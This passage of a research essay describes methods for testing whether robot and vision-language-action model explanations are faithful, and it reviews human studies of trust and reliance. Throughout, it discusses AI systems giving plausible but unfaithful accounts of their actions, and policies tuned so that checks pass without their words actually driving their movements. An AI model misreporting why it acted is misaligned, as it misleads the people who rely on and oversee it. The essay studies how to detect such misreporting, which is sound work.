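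A graded score can save many runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish by counting successes and failures but 18 with a continuous score. A tester studying a choice between two objects could measure how far the hand moves toward each one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with sequential testing, which lets a tester check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The tester has to choose this method in advance, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as the results look good produces too many false positives. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) investigates another way to save physical runs, which is to combine a few of them with many simulated ones.

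Sometimes a planned comparison is too small to detect the expected effect reliably. Trinh and colleagues calculated before their main run that, with ten tasks, one of their comparisons had only a 39% chance of doing so. They decided in advance to report the difference without a significance test, whatever the result.

### An invented example: the blue mug

Someone asks a kitchen robot for a mug. It brings the blue one and says, "I took the blue mug because the red one was behind the kettle." The tester recreates the scene 120 times, using three versions in random order. The example and all its numbers are invented.

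| Version of the scene | Robot takes the red mug | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Kettle removed | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Tea towel removed | 6 of 40 | 15% |

The unedited runs give the noise floor. The robot sometimes takes the red mug even with the kettle there, so a single replay without the kettle would prove little. Removing the towel is the placebo edit, because it disturbs the counter about as much as removing the kettle does, but the towel wasn't in front of either mug. Removing the towel made little difference, so the disturbance alone can't explain the kettle result.

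The effect beyond the placebo is 65% − 15% = 50 points. Its 95% interval is

0.50 ± 1.96 √(0.65 × 0.35/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40) = 0.50 ± 0.185

or about 31 to 69 points. If the tester ran all three versions from the same 40 starting positions, comparing matched runs would probably narrow this.

The tester also reads what the robot said. In 6 of the 26 runs where it took the red mug with the kettle gone, it still gave the kettle as the reason for its choice. These silent failures make up 23% of the switches, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 42%.

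Suppose the decision rule counts the kettle as a cause if the whole interval for its effect is above 20 points, and passes the robot's wording if silent failures are clearly below 10%. Only the kettle passes, so the tester can certify that the kettle influenced the choice in this kitchen, but not that the robot mentions a kettle only when one matters. If "behind the kettle" is partly a stock phrase, the original account was right partly by luck.

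The robot still took the blue mug in 14 of the 40 runs without the kettle, so something else often favors that mug. Perhaps it is closer, or its handle faces the robot. The account mentions neither. To look for omitted causes, the tester should change things the robot did not mention, for example by swapping the mugs or turning the handles, and check whether the robot's choice changes while its new explanation leaves out the difference.

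The robot also says that the red mug was *behind* the kettle. Removing the kettle doesn't test that detail, because the robot might avoid anything near a hot object. Moving the kettle to the other side of the red mug, at the same distance, would distinguish the two explanations. Supporting a claim about how the robot explains obstacles in general would require testing many kitchens and obstacles, with each kitchen's average counted as one observation.

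### Causes that hide each other

Removing one object at a time can miss real causes. If a cereal box also stands in front of the red mug, and either obstacle is enough to make the robot choose the blue one, removing only one obstacle won't change the robot's choice.

| Kettle | Cereal box | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Blue |
| Removed | Present | Blue |
| Present | Removed | Blue |
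| Removed | Removed | Red |

A tester who stopped after the third row would conclude that neither object mattered. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes the same problem in research on the inner workings of neural networks. In the paper's example, a standard one in philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but not if neither had.

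The remedy is to remove both objects, then put each back alone. The last row, with both removed, shows that together they mattered. Returning either the kettle or the box to that setup is enough to bring back the blue mug, so each is a sufficient cause. Mueller recommends this combination of removing and adding causes.

Testing every combination of objects quickly becomes impractical, since ten objects give 1,024 possible scenes. A shorter plan is to remove all ten and, if the robot's choice changes, put each one back by itself. This can miss objects that affect the choice only in combination, such as two boxes that block the mug together but not separately. Removing each object alone from the original scene reveals these cases. The plan takes 22 scenes in total, though it can still miss more complicated patterns.

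If the robot mentions only the kettle when the box alone was also enough to cause the action, it has named a real cause but falsely implied that it would have acted differently without the kettle, as with the robot that had the braking suppressor.

Editing the scene can't settle some cases. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit, and the bank turns her down. Her gender was the reason, because the bank never checked her score. But changing only her gender or only her score would still leave her without a loan. Adding causes doesn't help either, because a man with good credit would lose the loan if either his gender or his credit changed. A bank that checked credit first and gender second would make the same decision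 on every application.

Urbaniak and colleagues identify the cause by holding fixed a fact about the bank's process, that Alice never failed a credit check. This requires a causal model of how the bank decides. For a robot, a tester can get a similar model from its program if the program is readable. If the robot uses a learned policy and the tester can only edit the scene, the tester may have to report that at least one of two things mattered without knowing which.

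### Reading agreement and text edits together

For a robot that writes before it acts, the tester also has results from text edits. In the next table, "strong" means that the edit moved the action in the direction the new text called for, and clearly more than a placebo edit did.

| Agreement | Effect of text edits | Most likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | The same image or instruction produces both the words and the action, as in ORION | Edit the text where the image and instruction leave the choice open |
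| Low | Strong | The text steers the action, but the timing differs or the matching rules misread it, as in Alpamayo 1.5 | Compare the words with slightly earlier and later movements, and have people review the mismatches |
| High | Strong | The text controls the action in these scenes | Keep the stated action and change only the reason, then edit the scene |
| Low | None | The model learned to write and to move as largely separate skills | Confirm that both checks could have detected a link, then test tasks where only the text gives the goal |

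When agreement is high and text edits have no effect, a strong visual signal may be masking the text's contribution, as Nguyen and colleagues caution. When agreement and the effect of text edits are both high, the stated reason still needs testing. If a car writes "Stop for the pedestrian", the word "stop" alone may cause the braking, and the car might brake just as hard if the sentence gave a parked truck as the reason.

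Karnik and colleagues found low agreement between reasoning texts and movements in DeepThinkVLA, the model whose movements did not respond consistently to the meaning of the researchers' text edits. About 81% of its reasoning texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. During the next ten movements, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimeters in the rest.

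The agreement figure probably understates how well the robot's text matches its actions. A robot that writes "place the bowl on the plate" may need more than ten movements before it opens its hand, and fingers that are already closed can't close again. The weak response to edits is also limited to cases where the instruction is correct, since the text could redirect this model when the instruction was wrong.

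### Can behavior show that a robot reasons about physics?

Some accounts give a physical reason, such as "I lifted the pot slowly because it was heavy." Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning*, a position paper from June, challenge the usual evidence for such claims. They separate what a policy can learn from images and words about the objects and the goal, z_sem, from physical properties such as mass and friction, z_phys. They argue that current VLAs rest on an untested assumption:

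π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

This is the claim that once the policy knows what the objects are and what to do with them, their physical properties make almost no difference to the action it should take. Chen and colleagues doubt it because the models' backbones learn from still images and text, which don't show what happens when someone pushes or lifts an object. Two cartons can look identical but differ greatly in weight.

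Success rates don't show why a robot succeeded. It may have handled the physics well, understood the instruction, or faced a test that resembled its training. Even if it did handle the physics, the score doesn't show whether that ability came from the backbone or from robot data. Benchmarks also include only feasible instructions, so they can't show whether robot training has damaged a model's ability to recognize impossible ones.

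Chen and colleagues limit their argument to current evaluation protocols, although their title, read without qualification, would mean that no behavioral check could certify "because it was heavy". They propose keeping the instruction and the type of object fixed while varying the physical conditions, which is a scene edit, and they note that this needs no access to the model's internals. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to treat task success as evidence for an account, and it supports testing accounts with controlled changes. Where an ability came from matters less here, because if the pot's weight slowed the lift, the account is faithful regardless of what taught the robot to respond to weight.

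The best reply is to run such a test, as Xu (2026) did in October in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*. Xu made containers in LIBERO heavier without changing their shape. A milk carton went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and the instruction called it a "full carton of milk". Two controls kept the original weight, with the instruction saying "carton of milk" in one and "empty carton of milk" in the other. For open containers, Xu left the instruction unchanged and made the contents visible.

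Xu compared the ten movement commands that followed the grasp, using the ratio

R = d(original, changed) / ½ [d(original, original) + d(changed, changed)]

where *d* is the average distance between the commands in two runs. The denominator is a noise floor, so an R of 1 means that the change made no more difference than repeating the run.

Most of the six models stayed close to 1. SmolVLA reached 1.38 for the full containers and lifted them more slowly, but it also slowed down when Xu only reworded the name (1.40) and when the instruction said "empty" (1.35). An explanation that SmolVLA was lifting slowly because the carton was full would therefore have been plausible but unfaithful. Two other models lifted faster when the contents were visible.

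So a behavioral test can check a physical explanation, and here the result was negative. That result may not hold for models trained on other data. LIBERO gives every object the same low density, so these models had never needed to handle a heavy carton differently from a light one of the same size. The ratio is also fairly insensitive. A consistent shift of half a standard deviation would raise it only to about 1.06, so Xu's results don't exclude small adjustments.

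*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) tested throwing, where weight and balance matter more. It varied objects' mass, center of mass and friction independently of their appearance, and all three VLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time overall. Giving the models the true values roughly doubled their success, which suggests that they can use physical information when they have it. The low overall rate is weaker evidence about how the models handle physics than it seems, because the robot grasped the object in only about 21% of attempts. A tester checking a physical explanation should therefore score the throw or the lift separately from the grasp.

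## Testing what people conclude from a robot's account

Studies with people can show whether listeners can tell a faithful account from an unfaithful one, and whether accounts help them rely on the robot when it is right and step in when it is wrong. These studies can't establish that an account is faithful, so the tester has to find that out first. The checks described so far can be used for this because they don't depend on whether anyone believes the robot.

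### Trust, reliance and prediction

Researchers measure people's responses in three main ways. *Self-reported trust* is a rating on a questionnaire. *Observed reliance* is behavior such as following the robot's advice or leaving it unsupervised. *Prediction accuracy* is how often people correctly predict the robot's next action.

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, argue that explanations should bring people's trust into line with what the robot can do, rather than raise it, so a high trust rating is not good in itself. With this *calibrated trust*, people rely on a robot more when it is more reliable. For example, passengers should trust a car more on highways than in cities if it has plenty of training data from highways but little from cities. Sanneman and Shah also distinguish how well a robot does its task from how well it explains itself, since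 a robot that recognizes objects accurately may be bad at explaining its mistakes. They recommend combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behavior.

People's behavior and their survey answers can disagree. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise an unfamiliar robot while doing a task of their own. In the first trials, people who had received an explanation of the robot's expected behavior were more likely to concentrate on their own task. The difference faded over later trials, and the survey answers didn't reflect the changes in trust. A short experiment may therefore measure an effect that soon disappears, and a questionnaire may miss it.

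Researchers also have to score reliance separately for right and wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations affected people very differently. Of the participants who had first chosen correctly, 73.3% of those with no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion, compared with 36.9% of those with experience.

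More transparent communication doesn't necessarily make people less likely to side with a robot. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a home healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot whether its communication was low or high in transparency.

### The bottle-opening robot

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured trust and prediction. Their robot opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps that had to be pushed or pinched. It learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured the hand's pose and the forces on it. Two components helped the robot choose each action. A *symbolic planner* had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, tend to open a bottle. A *haptic model* used the forces on the gripper. The robot tried each of five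 bottles 31 times and did best when it used both components.

The researchers then divided 150 students into five groups. Everyone watched the robot succeed once and fail once with the same bottle, but the groups saw different explanations. The students rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and, after each step, predicted the robot's next action from eight options. The table compares each group with the one that saw only the video.

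| Explanation | Trust | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of the planner's steps | Higher (p = 0.027) | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Live display of the gripper's forces | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both displays | Higher (p = 0.019) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Text summary after the video | No clear difference | Higher (p = 0.036) |

Displaying the forces didn't raise trust, even though the haptic model outperformed the planner on the bottle with the pinch cap. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that foster the most trust don't necessarily contribute most to performance. This mismatch depends on the harder bottles, because the two components did about equally well across all five (p = 0.72). Still, it suggests that people could trust a robot more for displaying its plan, even when the forces on its gripper determined what it did.

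The evidence about prediction is stronger than the evidence about trust. With five groups, there are ten possible pairs of groups to compare on each measure, and the paper doesn't correct for this. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.005. Two of the differences in prediction meet that requirement, but none of the differences in trust do.

Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust. I think the two should stay separate, because a person can accurately predict that a robot will fail. The text summary may have helped people predict the robot without making them trust it more, which would be reasonable since the robot had just failed in one of two attempts. All the groups judged the same robot, so a higher rating was not necessarily better calibrated. To check calibration, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with the robot's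 success rate on that bottle.

### The reconnaissance robot

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) had each participant search buildings in an online game with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and reported whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal.

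The experiment tested every combination of two levels of robot ability and four kinds of message. One robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes called a building safe when there was a gunman inside. The message gave either the recommendation alone or the recommendation with readings from two sensors, readings from three sensors, or a statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

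Explanations made no significant difference to trust or decisions with the robot that was always right, but some helped a great deal with the faulty one. The last two columns of the table can be estimated from the paper's results, though the paper doesn't include them.

| Faulty robot's message | Trust (1 to 7) | Followed the robot | Correct decisions | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
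|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 79% | 56% |
| With two sensor readings | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 82% | 58% |
| With three sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93% | 36% |
| With confidence level | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 98% | 32% |

The estimates use the faulty robot's overall accuracy of 80%, which comes from a later paper by Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*. Let *a* be the share of right recommendations that people followed and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

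followed = 0.8a + 0.2b

correct = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

Two equations are enough to find both unknowns. The results are rough because a fatal mistake sent the team back to the start, so some people may have received more wrong recommendations than others.

*Compliance*, the overall share of recommendations that people followed, didn't differ significantly between the messages. But the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from about 23 points to 66. A tester who measured only compliance would have missed the main benefit of the explanations.

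The two-sensor message failed because it didn't help people decide. It reported that the camera had detected no gunman, but it gave participants no other evidence if they doubted the camera. The third sensor, a microphone, could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera detected nothing.

Two features of the experiment make these benefits less certain. Wang and colleagues added the three-sensor and confidence messages in a second round, so the groups that did best came from a later batch of participants. All 18 people with incomplete data were in groups that received explanations. If the people who dropped out were less careful than the rest, the explanations would look more helpful than they were.

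People who received confidence levels also rated their understanding of the robot's decisions much higher than people who received only the recommendation (5.51 out of 7 versus 3.66). A confidence level can help someone decide when to wear the gear, but it doesn't reveal that the camera is broken. Wang and colleagues found this worrying because people who felt they understood the robot wouldn't know what to repair.

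A later experiment used 45 locations and a robot that learned from its mistakes. People followed the robot's advice more and made more correct decisions when it explained both its decision and what it had learned than when it explained only its decision or gave no explanation.

Gurney and colleagues also found that people's own results affected their ratings of the robot. In both experiments the robot's readings followed a fixed script, so people with the same version received the same advice. In the first experiment, people who made more correct decisions rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity, even after the analysis accounted for the type of robot and how often they followed it. Those who made ten percentage points more correct decisions rated its benevolence about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale. An explanation that improves people's decisions could therefore raise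 their trust in the robot just because they did well.

### Varying whether the explanation is true

The reconnaissance robot's explanations came from its own decision process, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to unfaithful ones. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested this in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, though with a text classifier instead of a robot. The classifier labeled tweets as offensive or not. One version explained each label by highlighting the four words that had most influenced the classifier, another highlighted four random words, and a third highlighted nothing.

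The researchers checked that the first kind of highlighting was faithful. When they kept only the highlighted words, the classifiers gave their original labels at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% when they kept random words instead.

The 286 participants with valid data labeled 15 tweets, then labeled the same tweets again while seeing the classifier's label. The table shows how often they switched to the classifier's label when their first label differed from it.

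| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |

(A third classifier was right only 3% of the time. People's trust in it was low, at 1.9 to 2.0, whatever it highlighted.)

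Faithful and random highlighting both lowered trust in the 97% classifier, but only random highlighting lowered trust in the 76% one. The switching results are more troubling because faithful highlighting made people six times as likely to accept the 97% classifier's wrong answers, while hardly changing how often they accepted its right ones. Yet these people reported less trust on the questionnaire than people who saw no highlighting.

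The 36% comes from very little data. Each condition had about 32 people, and the 97%-accurate classifier gave each of them only about one wrong answer, so the 36% represents a dozen people at most. The result shows that a faithful explanation can make reliance worse, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Random words are also easy to recognize as a bad explanation. Unfaithful accounts that sound right are the most dangerous, and Papenmeier and colleagues left those for future research.

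In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) varied the explanations given by a simulated self-driving car. Their 232 participants each watched videos of nine driving situations, with three versions of each. The car drove identically in all three versions, but its explanation was accurate in one, right about what it was doing but wrong about why in another, and wrong about both in the third. After each video, participants rated their comfort in relying on the car, their preference for taking control, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving.

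All four ratings became less favorable as the errors increased. Confidence in the car's driving fell even though the driving hadn't changed. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that the pattern was very consistent across driving situations.

People were right to lose confidence if a car that misdescribes a pedestrian is also more likely to hit one. The lower ratings were a mistake if explanation errors are unrelated to driving errors.

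Kaufman and colleagues chose driving partly because ordinary viewers can spot errors in explanations of it. Seeing three explanations of the same drive probably made the errors more obvious. The experiment therefore shows how people react to mistakes they can notice, but it doesn't test whether they would notice an unfaithful account that fits the scene. The car also always drove correctly, so the ratings can't show whether bad explanations affect how well people catch bad driving.

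### When the listener cannot check

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, come closer to testing convincing but unfaithful explanations. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI's help. Some of the AI's suggestions came with a deliberately false explanation of how it had arrived at them. When people rated the responses one at a time, trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation (p = 0.60). People ranked the false explanations lower only when they compared responses side by side.

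A robot's user normally hears one account at a time, so the first result is more relevant to robots. However, the experiment relies on the assumption that the AI's ordinary explanations were faithful. Language models' explanations are often unfaithful, so people may have been comparing two kinds of unfaithful explanation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite this result and measure whether explanations help people recognize wrong answers. They showed five groups of 25 high school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right.

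| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

The table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they distinguished between the two as well as the group that saw arguments for both sides did. *False trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%.

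People accepted wrong answers least often when given arguments for both sides. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants' views on what helped them understand how the AI had reached its answers are more relevant to faithfulness. They found the argument for the answer helpful in 83.0% of cases, but the full reasoning text in only 56.5%. A different model, which had played no part in the decision, had written the argument afterward. People therefore preferred it to the text that the answering model had written while reaching its answer.

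Some users are less able than others to check a robot's account. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged robot guide dog. A language model described the obstacles the robot detected, and in some versions its planned route, in spoken phrases of up to eight words. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks. Each person walked with the robot six times and rated it after each walk.

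The correlation between satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot was 0.949. Young and colleagues suggest that better explanations are therefore critical for trust. But both ratings came from the same questionnaire, and someone who enjoyed the walk might give high scores throughout. The versions differed in how much the robot told people and how often, but not in whether its statements were true, so the experiment didn't test whether people could recognize a false account.

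The robot made some false statements by accident, such as announcing turns that didn't exist. One participant noticed a mismatch and was less satisfied with the robot's comments. Both participants who were blind or visually impaired trusted the robot partly because it sounded definite and didn't seem to be guessing. This is worrying because a language model can sound just as definite when it announces a turn that doesn't exist.

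### Predicting what the robot will do

An account that gives the real cause should help people predict what the robot will do in new situations, so researchers can test an account by checking those predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* shows why asking people how confident they are can't replace this test. Its 28 participants predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

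With 700 predictions in each phase, a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from considering the same question twice. In a few cases the explanation led people to make wrong predictions. One participant correctly predicted an answer about whether police work is dangerous, then changed the prediction because of a remark about mail carriers in the explanation.

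When the follow-up question barely differed from the original, the explanation had little to add because people already did well by assuming the model would give the same answer. For a robot, the tester should therefore choose situations where the stated cause and the most likely alternative lead to different actions. If a car cites a red light but is really responding to the vehicle ahead, the tester could use a red light with no vehicle in front. People who believed the account would wrongly predict that the car stops. Their accuracy could then fall below that of people who heard no account, which would be good evidence that the account had misled them.

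### Crossing true and false accounts with right and wrong actions

None of these experiments independently varied whether a robot's account was faithful and whether its behavior was right. Kaufman and colleagues changed the explanations but not the driving, while the reconnaissance experiment changed the robot's ability but not the truth of its explanations. Papenmeier and colleagues varied both accuracy and faithfulness, but they tested a classifier instead of a robot and used highlights that looked random.

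The missing experiment could use a robot that fetches boxes of medicine in a pharmacy. Its program would identify a box by the barcode if the label is readable and by the color if the label is crumpled. Either "I chose this box by its barcode" or "I chose this box by its color" would sound plausible for any box, but the program's record would show which is faithful. Participants would learn beforehand that the robot picks the wrong box much more often when it chooses by color. For each box, they would see a picture and decide whether to send the box out or check it by hand, which takes time. Their pay would depend on these decisions, and they wouldn't learn whether the boxes were right until the end.

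The test should have three groups: one hears faithful accounts, one hears the same sentences assigned to boxes at random, and one hears nothing. Random assignment keeps the wording and tone the same but removes the connection between each account and what caused the action. Reversing every account would be a worse test, because people could learn that "color" meant "barcode" and get correct information from false accounts. Each person should hear only one kind of account, since false ones are easier to spot next to true ones.

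The tester then measures how often each group sends out right and wrong boxes:

| Robot's choice | Faithful accounts | Randomly assigned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | r₁ | r₂ |
| Wrong box | w₁ | w₂ |

*Discrimination* is r − w, how often people rely on the robot when it is right minus how often they rely on it when it is wrong. Faithfulness changes discrimination by (r₁ − w₁) − (r₂ − w₂). If both reasons are equally common, about half of the randomly assigned accounts will be faithful by chance, so the tester should also analyze the false ones separately.

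Each person's discrimination score counts as one observation. If scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, the tester needs about 35 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 points, and about 140 per group for a difference of 10. Afterward, the tester could show everyone a shelf of boxes with crumpled labels and ask which box the robot will take. Only people given the faithful accounts have been told that the robot goes by color when a label is crumpled.

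Here are some invented results, with equal numbers of right and wrong boxes:

| Group | Mean trust (0 to 100) | Right boxes sent | Wrong boxes sent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 50 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Randomly assigned accounts | 65 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Faithful accounts | 60 | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

The randomly assigned accounts raised trust from 50 to 65 but halved discrimination. Hearing a reason might have made people look less closely at the box. A company that measured only trust would choose these accounts over the faithful ones.

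Even the share of correct decisions can hide the problem. With equal numbers of right and wrong boxes, that share falls from 70% with no account to 60% with randomly assigned accounts. But suppose that in everyday use the robot picks the right box 90% of the time, and people behave as they did in the experiment. The share then rises from 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 70% = 70% with no account to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% with randomly assigned accounts. The accounts appear to help because people spend less time checking boxes that were right, but people also send out twice as many wrong boxes, 6 in every 100 instead of 3.

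## Using the check to train or steer the robot

Comparing a robot's words with its movements can also help a developer correct mismatches, either by rejecting movements that don't match the words or by rewarding the robot in training for movements that do. After that, a good score on the same comparison is to be expected whether or not the words now drive the movements. To find out whether they do, the developer needs a separate check that wasn't used in the selection or training.

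### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

The arm that wrote that it needed the soup and then grasped the cream cheese had a correct plan and a wrong movement. Wu and colleagues correct such errors while the robot is working, without retraining it. Each time the model writes its next step, their system does the following:

1. The model generates ten movement sequences for that step. Each runs until the model would switch back to writing.
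2. A simulator plays out each sequence and shows where the objects would end up.
3. GPT-4o, a general model that reads images and text, receives the written step, the first image of the episode and the simulated final image. It answers whether the sequence achieved the step.
4. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

On ten familiar tasks, the arm succeeded 94% to 97% of the time, depending on how much data the model had trained on. The success rate stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions. It fell to 45% with a new camera viewpoint and background, but was still more than 17 points higher than the next-best method's. On new combinations of familiar skills, the gain over other methods was up to 15%.

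All of these tests ran in simulation, and the previews came from copies of the same simulator, so they showed almost exactly what each sequence would do. A physical robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could let bad sequences through.

The method also depends on how often the model produces a suitable movement. Suppose that each sequence has a 20% chance of achieving the written step, and that the verifier accepts 95% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones. These numbers are invented. The first accepted sequence is then good with probability

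(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.70

so selection raises the success rate for the step from 20% to about 70%. If only 2% of sequences are good, the same calculation gives 16%, because most of the accepted sequences are the verifier's mistakes. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o is least reliable when objects hide one another and when the outcome depends on fine contact between the gripper and an object.

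Selecting movements that match the robot's text doesn't show that the text caused the policy to produce them. A policy that ignored its text would still produce some sequences that happened to match it, and the verifier would select those. The text does influence the robot's behavior, because the verifier uses it to choose among sequences, but it may have no influence on the policy itself.

A tester can separate the two by editing the policy's copy of the text and the verifier's copy independently. If the policy's copy says "butter" and the arm still produces mostly soup-grasping sequences, the policy isn't following its text. The rejected sequences are useful too. If eight out of ten fail, the policy's unfiltered agreement with its own words is about 20%, and a team that logs only the executed movements will never see that number. (The system stops at the first success, so measuring this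 means letting the verifier judge all ten on a sample of steps.)

This kind of filter also enforces wrong plans. If the written plan is for butter when the person asked for soup, the filter discards the correct action sequences. That rarely mattered on the familiar tasks, where the written plans were always correct.

### Checking the target before the arm moves

A check can take less compute if it uses the direction in which the arm is about to move instead of a simulation. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) built one in *STAGE* for policies that produce no text, so it compares the movement with the person's instruction instead of with the robot's account.

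They first measured how much the instruction affected the movement. They kept the image fixed and changed the target object in the instruction, describing it by its position relative to another object. A separate vision-language model identified the new target in 95.8% of 600 cases, but OpenVLA's movement changed noticeably in only 7.7%. A change counted as noticeable if it was larger than 95% of the changes caused by rewording the instruction without changing its meaning, so a policy whose movement didn't depend on the target would still score about 5%.

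The check itself compares two angles. Let *v* be the direction in which the hand is about to move, *pₑ* the hand's position, *pₜ* the position of the intended object and *p_w* that of a competing one:

cₜ = cos(v, pₜ − pₑ)  and  c_w = cos(v, p_w − pₑ)

A cosine of 1 means the hand is heading straight for the object. If cₜ exceeds c_w by more than a set margin, the movement counts as aimed at the target. If c_w exceeds cₜ by more than that margin, the movement counts as aimed at the wrong object. Otherwise, it counts as ambiguous. On the 600 examples, the check flagged 45.5% of OpenVLA's movements as wrong or ambiguous.

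The same formula could test an account. Suppose a robot writes that it is reaching for the soup. The soup is 30 centimeters ahead of its hand and 40 to the left, and the cream cheese is 40 ahead and 30 to the left. If the hand moves straight ahead, the cosines are 0.6 for the soup and 0.8 for the cheese, so a check with a margin of 0.1 would stop the arm. If the hand moves diagonally between them, both cosines are 0.99 and the check wouldn't show which object the robot is reaching for. The check would also flag an arm that was going around an obstacle, and it doesn't test the grasp.

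Jin and colleagues then used the check to choose among candidate movements, as Wu and colleagues did. Every selected movement was necessarily aimed at the right object, because the check was used to select it. They also followed the arm for 100 steps and scored it with measures that the check didn't use. The arm approached the wrong object in 60% of these runs, compared with 72% without selection, a far smaller improvement than the perfect score on the check would suggest.

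Their system also decides whether the robot should act at all. A language model extracts the target and any forbidden actions from the instruction, and the system holds back if the instruction is blank or impossible, or if it prohibits the action. They report that this cut "blind execution" of invalid instructions from 92.7% to 2.8%, while 94.0% of normal commands still went through. The two blind-execution rates aren't measured in quite the same way, since 92.7% is how often OpenVLA moved almost as it had for the valid instruction and 2.8% is how often the new system failed to hold back.

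The invalid instructions in that test also followed fixed templates. On 300 invalid instructions with freer wording, the system let 22.0% through. Simply asking the language model whether to act did better on that set, letting through 13.0% of invalid instructions and 98.2% of normal ones.

### Better paths without better reasoning

Unlike a run-time filter, training changes the policy. The usual training for driving models rewards accurate paths, in the hope that the reasoning also improves. Foutter and colleagues examined whether it does, using the 200 driving samples mentioned at the start, which compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator saw the image and both versions' reasoning texts, and judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version had the lower path error, sideways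 and along the road.

Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later text was better, but it also improved when both texts were equally unrelated to the scene and when the annotator preferred the earlier text. When the two texts were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene.

Foutter and colleagues ask whether the policy had learned to bypass its text. The comparison can't answer that, because a model could write "slow down for the curve" and act on those words both before and after training, but have become better at judging how much to slow down. The result does show that rewarding accurate paths can't be relied on to improve the reasoning.

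### The Pinocchio critic

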